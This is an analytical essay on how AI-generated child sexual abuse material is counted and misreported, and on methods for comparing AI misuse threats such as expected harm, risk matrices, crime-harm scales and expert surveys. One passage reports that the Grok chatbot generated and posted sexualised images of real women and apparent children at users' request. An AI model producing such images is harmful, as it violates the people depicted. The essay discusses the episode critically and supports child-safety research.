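In October 2026, news outlets around the world reported that AI-generated child abuse images had risen by 40%, a figure from an IWF release published on 5 October. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that IWF analysts identified 6,310 images in the first six months of 2026, compared with 4,512 in the whole of 2025. The calculation is correct, but the percentage is easy to misunderstand because it compares six months with a full year.

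The headline compares six months of 2026 with all twelve of 2025, so it understates how fast the count was growing. The monthly average rose 180%, from 376 images to 1,052. But 2025 was a low year for still images, which makes the increase look larger. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025 together. Subtracting the other published figures leaves about 7,000 still images in 2024. The monthly average in early 2026 was about 80% higher than in 2024.

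The new figures also leave out video, as InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026) notes in its summary of The Guardian's report. This omission is serious because analysts think some offenders switched from still images to video in 2025, when better video models became available. If so, the number of still images could fall while the problem was getting worse. The IWF's annual page gives 4,586 images for 2025 instead of 4,512, which would reduce the 40% to 38%.

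How much the problem grew between 2024 and 2025 depends almost entirely on the unit:

| IWF measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (January–June only) | 42 | 210 | Up 400% |
| Reports containing AI-generated CSAM | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |
| Images and videos together | 7,063 | 8,029 | Up 14% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | About 265 times as many |
| Still images | About 7,000 | 4,586 | Down by about a third |

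All five figures come from the IWF. The web page figures are in a release by the IWF (2025), and the 14% is in its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Depending on which are chosen, the figures can support a claim that the material increased more than two hundredfold or that it declined. The growth in video is the most important change, since 65% of the AI videos were in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. But the totals also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports, so none of them measures how much material exists.

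### How 380,000 reports misled the public

Suppose a man makes 100 images of one girl and posts them on one web page, and 50 people then share one of them on social networks. The IWF could record one report and 100 images, while NCMEC could receive 50 reports about copies of the same image. If another network starts to scan its users' uploads, the number of reports will rise, even though nobody has made a new image and there is still only one victim.

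In 2025 the IWF's 491 reports contained an average of about 16 criminal images and videos each. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies sent to NCMEC that year were unique. Pictures of one child, possibly none of them made with AI, have appeared in NCMEC's files more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

The most misleading count came from a box marked "Generative AI" that companies can tick when they report suspected CSAM to NCMEC. Companies ticked it on 485,000 reports in the first half of 2025, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The New York Times described a flood of AI-generated images, and a press release for a US Senate bill repeated the claim.

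In January 2026 Bloomberg found that 380,000 of those reports had come from Amazon, which said none of them concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had compared data it planned to train its models on with a list of hashes, digital fingerprints that identify known abuse images, and reported the matches. Pfefferkorn calculates in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that at least 78% of the "Generative AI" reports therefore involved no AI-generated CSAM. Amazon had also set its scanner to flag anything that might be a match, so many of the files were probably not CSAM at all.

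Amazon was right to look for abuse images before training its models, and a company that never looked would have had nothing to report. But Amazon's reports were of little use because they included neither the files nor their source. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes the company as saying that it had warned NCMEC about this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024. Pfefferkorn criticises Amazon for sending hundreds of thousands of unexplained reports, and NCMEC for using a form that could not distinguish an abuse image found in training data from one that a model had made.

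NCMEC has since published a breakdown of the 1.5 million reports for 2025:

- 1.1 million from Amazon's AI division, with no information that police could act on
- over 145,000 about people who used AI to alter or otherwise engage with an existing abuse file
- over 133,000 that mentioned AI without explaining its role
- over 30,000 about attempts to generate CSAM
- over 12,000 about CSAM that other companies found in training data
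- over 7,000 about people who generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM
- over 3,000 about other uses, such as sexual conversations with chatbots

Fewer than one report in a hundred was about somebody generating or possessing the finished material. The broader total of 182,000, which also includes attempts and altered files, is still large and is a better measure of misuse.

Publications have continued to repeat the original misreading since it was corrected. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a leading machine learning conference in July, still cites more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material in the first half of 2025. In November the research institute Childlight reported a rise of more than 8,400% in two years. Radar Digital's *Child exploitation and AI* (2026) notes that the underlying NCMEC reports cover different uses of AI. The percentage matches an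 increase from 4,700 reports in 2023 to about 400,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure seems to exclude Amazon's reports but include reports that didn't specify how AI was used.

### Police figures and what children report

Police figures add little to these counts, because ordinary crime statistics do not readily separate AI images from photographs. Police agencies more often publish the results of particular operations. In February 2025, for example, Europol announced 25 arrests in an international investigation of a group that distributed AI-generated CSAM. Arrest numbers depend on what police chose to investigate and could prove, and one arrest may involve a handful of images or many thousands.

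Children report cases that hotlines and police would not otherwise find. Report Remove, a British service run by the IWF and the charity Childline, lets under-18s report sexual images of themselves. According to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), 420 reports in the first half of 2026 included at least one picture the child believed was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 420 reports contained imagery that met the legal definition of CSAM. They did not confirm that AI had made it, and the service's definition of a fake includes ordinary image editing. Children have been able to mark an image as fake only since 2025, so some of the rise may come from greater awareness of the option.

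Surveys suggest that the true number of victims is far higher. Kale and colleagues cite a survey by the child safety organisation Thorn, in which one in 17 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they had been the victim of a fake nude image. About 21 million Americans are that age, so the result implies more than a million victims, while NCMEC knows of 275 who have been identified. The two figures measure very different things. Many teenagers never tell an adult, and a fake nude does not always meet the legal definition of CSAM. Some teenagers may also believe that an image exists when it doesn't, and others may not know that one does.

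Survey estimates of how often extortion involves AI-made or digitally altered material vary widely. In an American survey by Thorn, 13% of victims said the offender had used AI to make the material. In an Australian survey of young people, 41% said someone had digitally manipulated the material. The Australian question covered every kind of digital editing, which may explain much of the difference.

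The evidence on schools is especially unclear. In another Thorn survey, one in ten minors knew of peers who had used AI to make explicit images of other children, but this doesn't show how many pupils had done so. If one boy in a school of 1,000 makes such an image and everyone hears about it, the other 999 could all answer yes. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* concludes that the prevalence of AI-generated CSAM remains unclear and that there is little expert consensus on how common it is in schools. A useful survey would ask pupils about their own experience, define a fake precisely, and put the same questions to a representative sample every year.

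### Grok in January 2026

Most of the material in these counts comes from people who hide what they do. But in late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to sexualise photographs of women and girls, and Grok posted many of the results publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that it believed Grok had produced on X over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the total were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated that Grok had produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

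The estimate for children corresponds to about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000. Judging whether each person looked under 18 and whether the picture was sexualised adds more uncertainty. Sexualised images can include a child in a bikini, which may be harmful without meeting the legal definition of CSAM. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that Grok made several times as much CSAM in 11 days as the IWF found in the following six months. However, the estimates show how quickly a popular service with weak safeguards can spread this kind of abuse.

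X first restricted image generation to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X under Britain's Online Safety Act on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one under the EU's Digital Services Act two weeks later. California's attorney general also began an investigation. Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary at the time, said she had sped up a ban on creating non-consensual intimate images with AI, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026).

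NCMEC lists xAI among 12 companies for which more than half of the reports in 2025 lacked enough information to show where the offence took place. NCMEC noted a significant improvement in early 2026.

Committed offenders are more cautious than the people who used Grok in public. The IWF found that members of some dark web forums warn one another against using models that run on a company's servers, because the company could identify them. Some forums ban anyone who tries to use one. Better safeguards on commercial chatbots would therefore protect many children from classmates and strangers on social media, but would do much less to stop offenders on these forums, who prefer open-weight models.

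### Why image models are hard to test

The ban on making CSAM hinders the testing of AI models in the United States as well as in Britain. American law allows hotlines such as NCMEC to store CSAM and use it to train detection software, but not to generate it. According to Kale and colleagues, only law enforcement is allowed to generate it, and police may lack the money or expertise to test AI models. Developers report either testing with harmless substitutes or avoiding such tests altogether. The material can also traumatise the people who have to look at it.

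As a result, there is no standard test for comparing how easily an offender could misuse different image models. Substitutes for child sexual abuse material are useful in testing only if a model responds to them as it would to the actual material, and researchers cannot legally check whether it does.

One way to avoid the problem is to examine a model without having it generate images. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) feed random noise into an adapted image model and record the activity inside it. They average the results over many noise samples and compare them with results from models whose training they know. A program then learns to tell harmful adaptations from harmless ones. They first tried this on 2,000 models they had trained themselves, half on adult pornography and half on ordinary pictures. They then tested it on models from public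 websites and, through organisations with legal authority to hold them, on models adapted to produce CSAM. The method reliably identified the harmful models.

A website that receives hundreds of thousands of adapted models a month could use such a method to screen them, which would be impossible if staff had to inspect pictures from each. The method could also help prosecutors. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that investigators may have to show that a model was specialised for making CSAM before they can treat it as illegal. But the method detects only models that someone has trained directly on the harmful material. It cannot show that a general model is safe, because a model can produce abuse images without having been specialised for it.

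Britain's new permission for authorised organisations to test models deals with the legal obstacle more directly. AISI, which explained its approach in December 2025, is helping the Home Office design the conditions for testing, including measures to stop images from leaking and to protect researchers' wellbeing. AISI does not present testing as sufficient, and its protocol with Thorn also recommends that developers make models harder to misuse from the start, and that websites hosting other people's models monitor them, restrict access and respond to abuse. Separately, AISI is mapping how offenders create and exchange the material to find where intervention would help most.

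### Training data and open-weight models

Developers can remove known CSAM from training data by matching hashes, but a model may still be able to generate it by combining what it has learned from separate pictures of children and of adult sexual content. Child safety organisations therefore advise developers to keep pictures of children out of any training data that contains adult sexual material, and companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta have pledged to follow their recommendations.

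In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested how well removing pictures of children from training data prevents models from generating CSAM. They compared more than 20 ways to detect these pictures automatically, and the best found 94% of them. If a training set contained 100 million pictures of children, that method would miss 6 million. The team then trained models on filtered data and tested whether they could still combine two ideas, using a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for CSAM. They concluded that filtering gives limited protection when a company keeps control of the model and none when it publishes the weights. Filtering also made the models worse at legitimate tasks, such as drawing a playground.

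The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) appears more optimistic. It describes careful selection and filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from an open-weight model. Both assessments can be right, because the other safeguards are even easier to remove, while undoing the effect of filtering takes at least some further work. Filtering is therefore worth doing, but it does not justify claiming that an open-weight model cannot produce CSAM.

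The Singapore Consensus describes the science of child safety as comparatively mature, while Kale and colleagues list 15 unsolved problems. The two seem to conflict partly because they refer to different areas of the science. Hash matching is well established, and companies that do not use it have little excuse. But researchers do not yet know how to prove that a model cannot produce abuse images, or how to make an open-weight model resist later changes.

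AISI accepts that checks before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models. Governments and companies can still limit future misuse by testing new image and video models before anyone publishes their weights, and by getting hosting websites to remove models adapted for abuse. Removing these models from ordinary websites would make them harder for most people to find, including teenagers. The most determined offenders could still get them from the dark web, where the IWF found 202 such models on a single forum in December 2025.

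## Why the severity of these threats is hard to compare

The evidence on the three threats takes different forms. Researchers have test scores and a few laboratory trials for biological weapons, simulated break-ins and case reports for cyber attacks, and counts of images and reports for AI-generated CSAM. An official who wants to rank the threats by severity has to convert this evidence into one quantity. Risk analysts usually use expected harm, which is easy to define but very hard to calculate for these threats.

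### Expected harm and AI's share of it

To calculate expected harm, an analyst lists every possible outcome, multiplies the probability of each by the harm it would do, and adds up the results:

expected harm = (probability 1 × harm 1) + (probability 2 × harm 2) + …

If a type of attack has a 90% chance of killing nobody in a given year, a 9% chance of killing 10 people and a 1% chance of killing 1,000, the expected harm is 0 + 0.9 + 10, or 10.9 deaths. The least likely outcome accounts for 10 of those deaths, so an analyst who left it out would get an answer about twelve times too small. According to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a reliable analysis needs a realistic and, in principle, complete description of the ways the present could lead to the outcomes of concern. Nobody has such a description for AI-assisted biological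 attacks.

Expected harm includes damage that people would do anyway. AI's own contribution is a difference:

AI's contribution = expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI

This is also called marginal harm. The two quantities can put the same threats in opposite orders, as in this invented example:

| | Deaths if it happens | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Expected deaths with AI | AI's contribution |
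|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate disease outbreak | 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 30 | 10 |
| Cyber attack on hospitals | 100 | 5% | 20% | 20 | 15 |

The outbreak is more dangerous than the cyber attack, but AI adds more to the danger of the cyber attack. A health ministry deciding how many vaccines to store should look at expected deaths, while a regulator deciding whether to restrict a model should look mainly at how much danger AI adds. AI can also lower the overall danger, because it may help defenders repair software or develop treatments.

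Most of the terms in these formulas are estimates or blanks:

| Term | Biological weapons | Cyber attacks | AI-generated CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it happens | No AI-assisted attack on record; future chance estimated | Known for some cases; no full count | Happening now; hotline counts give a minimum |
| Harm each time | Estimated, with no clear upper limit | Known in money for some past attacks; estimated for the worst | Described by victims, but with no agreed unit |
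| Harm without AI | Estimated from very few past attacks | Partly known from earlier attacks | Small for the images themselves; unknown for contact abuse |
| AI's contribution | Missing | Missing | Large for the images; missing for contact abuse |

The third row, AI's contribution, is easiest to fill in for CSAM, even though the total harm is hard to quantify. Before image generators existed, offenders could fake photographs with ordinary editing software, but few had the skill to do it well and none could produce thousands of realistic images in a day.

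Insurers have a financial reason to estimate losses from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but they have trouble doing so. The Geneva Association (2026), a research body for the insurance industry, finds that the possible scale and uncertainty of losses from a CBRN incident limit how much of the risk insurers can cover. Governments would probably bear much of the cost of a major attack, and they have no better record of past losses.

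### A worked comparison from the British register

The bands in Britain's National Risk Register are precise enough for a rough calculation. Risk A has a 0.2–1% chance of happening within two years and a catastrophic impact (for example, more than 1,000 deaths). Risk B has a 5–25% chance of happening within two years and a moderate impact (for example, 41–200 deaths).

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
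| Lowest expected deaths | 0.2% × 1,000 = 2 | 5% × 41 = about 2 |
| Highest expected deaths | 1% × 1,000 = 10, and more if the attack kills more than 1,000 | 25% × 200 = 50 |

The ranges overlap, so readers cannot tell from the scores alone which risk is greater. If risk A would kill just over 1,000 people, its expected deaths are between 2 and 10, and risk B could be many times worse. But expected deaths rise to between 200 and 1,000 if risk A would kill 100,000, which makes it worse than anything in risk B's square.

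The register's entry for cyber attacks on infrastructure has the same scores as risk B. The entry for larger-scale CBRN attacks is scored as catastrophic in impact and under 5% in likelihood, so it could match risk A. Even if its likelihood were 1–5%, the scores would not show which entry has more expected deaths, because the range for CBRN attacks would start at 10, well inside risk B's range.

The two entries cover attacks of every kind, with or without AI, so these figures are not forecasts of AI misuse. Either impact score may be based on harms other than deaths. The calculation also uses only one scenario for each risk, but calculating expected harm requires every possible scenario.

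### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

The American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox calculated in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. In many of the other pairs, the hazards share a rating although one hazard is far greater, or they are rated in the wrong order.

His most serious criticism concerns sets of risks in which the severe ones are rare and the milder ones frequent. Cox considered a matrix that divides likelihood and severity, each measured from 0 to 1, into a low half and a high half. A risk that is low on both gets a low rating, a risk that is high on both gets a high rating, and the rest are medium. The three risks below follow a pattern he used, in which likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75:

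| Likelihood | Severity | Likelihood × severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.14 | Low |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.09 | Medium |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |

In this pattern, whenever two risks have different ratings, the larger risk has the lower rating. An official who followed the matrix would therefore do worse than one who tossed a coin, and Cox called such matrices "worse than useless".

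AI misuse broadly fits the pattern that worried Cox, in which more severe harms are less likely, although real risks rarely follow it exactly. A biological attack that killed thousands would be very rare, while offenders make abuse images every day. The register's CBRN entries also become less likely as they become more severe.

The British matrix avoids part of the problem by showing likelihood and impact separately, but if officials combine the two scores, the ranking can depend on the method they use. For example, risk A might score 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and risk B might score 4 and 3. Adding the scores gives both risks 7, but multiplying them gives risk A 10 and risk B 12. Officials could not tell from either result whether risk A would kill 1,000 people or 100,000.

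Even the impact score depends on how officials combine different harms. In 2015, according to the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, they scored deaths, illness or injury, social disruption, economic harm and psychological impact from 0 to 5, and took the mean. An attack that scored 5 for deaths, 2 for psychological impact and 1 for everything else would have averaged 2, below an event that scored 3 in every category. The present method gives the most weight to the most severe consequences, so the deadly attack could easily rank first.

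Journalists sometimes compare the scores without the scenarios behind them. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* correctly noted that cyber attacks on infrastructure had an impact score of 3 in the 2023 register, compared with 2 for small-scale CBRN attacks. It also mentioned that large-scale CBRN attacks were in the catastrophic band. But its headline compared the cyber threat with that of chemical weapons, and which is more severe depends on which CBRN attack is meant.

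### The planning defence

Officials can reply that they do not intend the use Cox was criticising. According to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials designed the impact criteria to correspond broadly to the government's planning assumptions, such as the number of casualties that hospitals should be ready for. A planner can use a scenario and its impact score to estimate how many ambulances a region might need without knowing which of two risks has the higher expected harm.

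This argument supports the matrix well as a planning tool, but it gives less support to the UK government's list of the most significant risks, because readers will naturally take that list as guidance on where to spend money.

The planning defence also depends on having the right scenarios. In a House of Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2023), the opening speaker recalled that officials had ranked a pandemic among the highest-priority risks but expected influenza. They had estimated that a coronavirus might cause up to 100 deaths. By January 2023, Covid-19 had caused about 211,000.

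The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) reports that officials have started to use several varied scenarios for a risk instead of relying on one. They had previously assumed that a plan for influenza would largely work for other respiratory diseases. Using several scenarios should make planning more robust, but it would also make it harder to place a threat such as AI-assisted biological attack in a single square of a risk matrix.

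### Common scales for deaths, trauma and rights

Even if officials knew exactly how many people each threat would harm, they would still need to compare a death from anthrax with the distress of a girl whose classmates have shared a fake sexual image of her. Criminologists and economists have developed two kinds of scale for comparing crimes, one based on prison sentences and the other on money.

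The Cambridge Crime Harm Index, which Lawrence Sherman and colleagues published in 2016, weights each offence by the starting-point prison sentence, in days, that English sentencing guidelines set for a first offender. A murder counts for 5,475 days and a rape for 1,825. An area with one extra murder and a hundred fewer shoplifting offences would look safer in a simple count of crimes, but much worse on the index.

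The Home Office's *The Economic and Social Costs of Crime* (2018) estimates the cost of a crime by adding up what people spend to prevent it, its physical and emotional harm, lost work, health care, and the cost of police and courts. The total was about £3.2 million for a homicide, £39,000 for a rape and £550 for a cyber crime against an individual.

| Scale | Homicide or murder | Rape | Rapes equal to one killing |
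|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Crime Harm Index | 5,475 days | 1,825 days | 3 |
| Home Office cost estimates | About £3.2 million | About £39,000 | About 82 |

Both scales are reasonable attempts to measure harm, but their ratios of the harm of a killing to the harm of a rape differ by a factor of 27. Part of the reason is that a criminal sentence reflects the offender's guilt as well as the victim's injury, while most of the Home Office figure for homicide comes from the value it places on a lost life. The choice of scale could easily change how biological weapons rank against sexual crimes.

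Each scale has further problems with AI-generated CSAM. A sentencing index depends on national law, so an image of an invented child kept at home might carry no weight in the United States but substantial weight in Britain. One conviction can also cover a single image or ten thousand. In 2021 the Home Office estimated that contact child sexual abuse in England and Wales cost at least £10.1 billion a year, but that total excludes abuse that happens only through images.

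The cost estimates are also a poor guide to the worst cyber attacks. The £550 average mostly reflects viruses and hacked personal accounts, so nobody could use it to estimate the damage from an attack like NotPetya.

These scales are most useful within one kind of crime. Police could use sentence weights to track whether the AI-generated material they seize is becoming more severe, and a ministry could use cost estimates to argue for better support for victims. The scales are less useful for comparing three very different threats, because the weights depend on value judgements that people disagree about, and putting those judgements into weights mostly hides the disagreement instead of resolving it.

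Rights violations are even harder to convert to a common scale. Under the United Nations panel's approach, an abuse image wrongs the child in it, and the wrong is no smaller when a child recovers more quickly or needs less therapy. A biological attack also violates its victims' rights. An analyst can count the victims of each threat, but the count does not show how to weigh a loss of dignity against a loss of life.

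### Different time patterns and different evidence

A rare disaster and a daily crime can have the same expected harm but look very different in annual statistics. A 0.5% chance every two years of an attack that kills 10,000 people amounts to 25 expected deaths a year, the same as a crime that kills 25 people every year. The crime would appear in every annual report, but the attack would happen about once in 400 years, so its official count would be zero in almost every year.

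Officials also have more chances to learn from frequent crimes. If one group of websites removes image models adapted for abuse and another does not, researchers can compare what happens over the following months. They would learn little from comparing the number of biological attacks in countries with and without DNA screening, because both numbers will almost certainly be zero.

Unlike the legal thresholds for catastrophic risk, expected harm can include the cumulative harm from many separate offences. The total still depends on the period and place the analyst chooses. Compared with one attack on a British water company, a year's abuse images from the whole world would look much worse, and a week's images from one county much less serious.

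Severity is also hard to compare because capability tests show what might become possible, often before anyone has done it, while incident counts show what investigators have found, often long after it began. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months. Martin reported in November that Britain's cyber security chief had since warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, although exploitation had not yet grown to match. Both the warnings and the lack of a matching rise are evidence, and five months is too short a time to dismiss either.

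The evidence on AI-assisted biological weapons comes from tests, since there are no attacks to count, while the evidence on AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) comes from counts of images, as no standard test exists. Biology scores therefore indicate harm that could happen, and image counts record harm that already has. Comparing how steeply the two rise does not show which threat is more severe.

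Some of the evidence is also secret. Britain's full risk assessment is classified, and so is much of what intelligence agencies know about who wants to use a biological weapon. AI companies hold the records of what their customers asked. Outsiders could correct the misread figures on AI-generated CSAM because those figures were public, but they can't correct a similar mistake in a classified estimate. Secrecy may be necessary, but having the most confidential evidence doesn't make a threat the gravest or the most exaggerated.

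### What 272 experts thought

When measurements are missing, researchers can ask experts to estimate severity instead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers.

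The researchers recruited people through direct invitations, referrals, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Participants needed at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Of 826 people invited directly or through referrals, 163 completed the survey. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them.

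For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions. They also judged who was most vulnerable and who was responsible for acting. Everyone then chose the three risks that worried them most, whether or not they had expertise in them.

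Biological weapons, cyber attacks and other weapons were grouped in one category. The category's average severity was 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave it a 21% chance (95% interval 15.1–27.5%) of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual, and a 12% chance with pragmatic precautions. More experts chose it as a top concern than any other category, though only 26.8% did so.

These results support giving weapons and cyber attacks a high priority, but they cannot show which of the two is worse, because an expert worried about engineered viruses and another worried about attacks on banks could give identical answers. The researchers acknowledge that the category covers everything from national programmes for autonomous weapons to individuals misusing ordinary AI tools.

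CSAM has no score of its own. It is one example in the "toxic content" category, which also includes hate speech, pornography and profanity, and which focuses more on users exposed to such material than on the children depicted in it. The fraud and scams category also includes the creation of humiliating or sexual imagery. Neither category's score measures how severe the experts consider AI-generated CSAM.

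The scale for rating harm also fit AI-generated child sexual abuse material poorly. Moderate to severe injuries without loss of life counted as only "minor" physical harm, the second of five levels. Major rights violations affecting thousands of people were "substantial", the third. Toxic content counted as catastrophic only if it led to something like civil war or a general inability to tell what is true. The experts gave every category at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with precautions, but for toxic content that figure refers to social collapse, not the abuse of children.

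The 21% figure for weapons and cyber attacks is also easy to misread, because "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or a comparable disaster of another kind. A cyber attack ten times as costly as NotPetya would reach the financial threshold even if it killed no one, so multiplying 21% by a million deaths would not give a meaningful estimate of expected deaths.

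Saeri and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their participants were specialists in AI risk with no proven forecasting record, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Of those who gave a region, 79% were from Europe or North America. Experts rated only the subjects they knew, so different groups scored different risks. They disagreed most about the chance of extreme outcomes. The researchers say their results are broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", so a figure of 21% could differ from another estimate by up to a factor of ten.

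The exact order deserves little weight because the averages for the five most severe risks ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49. The order also changed with the question: overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth for severity. The survey ended before testers found large improvements in AI hacking in 2026. It is useful evidence of what specialists feared in late 2025, but it does not provide the missing probabilities.

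### Four views on which harm should come first

Better data would narrow these disagreements but not end them, because people also differ about what matters most. There are four common positions.

One way to rank threats is to put those with the most extreme possible outcomes first. A pandemic could kill millions of people, and a society might never recover from it. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity cannot deal with such dangers by trial and error, because it might not survive the first error. Even a small probability of catastrophe can dominate a calculation of expected harm. A one in 10,000 chance of 10 million deaths equals 1,000 expected deaths, far more than most crimes cause.

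Expected loss depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure. For a disaster that would kill 10 million people, the expected loss is 1,000 deaths if the chance is one in 10,000, but only one death if the chance is one in 10 million. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the typical specialist put the chance of human extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 at 1%, while the typical superforecaster, someone with a proven record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.01%. Anyone can also make a hypothetical disaster outrank every real crime by assuming a large enough death toll. Supporters of the method can reasonably answer that refusing to estimate the probability amounts to treating it as zero. Their argument is most persuasive for cheap precautions that would be worthwhile even at the low end of the estimates.

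One approach is to put present harm first. Children whose classmates make sexual images of them need help now, and officials can see whether a measure is working. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers made a related argument in response to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They objected that the letter focused on imagined future risks and ignored harms that companies were already causing. Fairness is another reason to put present harm first, since the people already harmed often have less influence than those who worry about distant disasters.

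A government that acts only after people have been harmed cannot prevent the first attack. At the end of 2018 nobody had died of Covid-19, and spending on pandemic preparation would have looked like money taken from patients who were already ill. The future victims of an attack will be as real as today's. The best reason to put present harm first is therefore that the evidence about it is better and measures against it are more likely to work. That reason is weaker when a measure against a future threat is also known to be effective.

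One view is that child abuse is an absolute wrong, so it is a mistake to ask how many abuse images are as bad as one cyber attack. The philosopher Robert Nozick described rights as "side constraints", limits on what anyone may do to others, however much good might come of it. A court does not acquit someone of making abuse images on the grounds that they also prevented a larger number of thefts. Putting a price on the abuse could also suggest that enough money would make it acceptable.

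This is a convincing reason for a ban, but it does not determine how much to spend on enforcement. Police forces have a limited number of investigators, and one who is searching for an abuser cannot also search for a poisoner. Mass murder is an absolute wrong too, so the principle cannot be used to decide how to divide staff between the two crimes. Nor does it rule out exceptions to the ban, such as Britain's testing defence, which is meant to protect children. It is consistent to believe that nobody may ever abuse a child and that officials must still decide how much to spend on preventing abuse.

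The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that some values are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. An assessor who accepts this might describe each threat separately instead of ranking them, reporting who is harmed, how many people are harmed, how reversible the harm is, and how good the evidence is. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) does something similar for six AI risks, including CBRN and cyber offence but not CSAM. It compares them on seven dimensions, such as whether someone intends the harm and whether it spreads beyond the people directly involved, and does not combine these into a total.

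Profiles also have weaknesses. Chin classifies the effects of CBRN misuse as mostly limited to the people directly involved, which is hard to accept for a contagious disease. More generally, ministers divide funding among these threats whether or not anyone publishes a ranking. If they refuse to explain how, the split may end up depending on lobbying and headlines.

Even so, this last position is the most defensible for a public assessment, provided that officials explain their spending separately. They can often do so without a ranking by working out how likely a threat would have to be to justify the cost of a measure. For example, a £20 million programme might halve the chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people. If the government values preventing a death at £2 million, the deaths from one attack would be valued at £20 billion, so the programme is worthwhile if the original chance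 is above 0.2%. Experts who disagree about the exact probability might still agree on whether it is above that threshold. For AI-generated CSAM, officials could compare measures by their cost per child protected, without deciding how many of those children are equal to one death.
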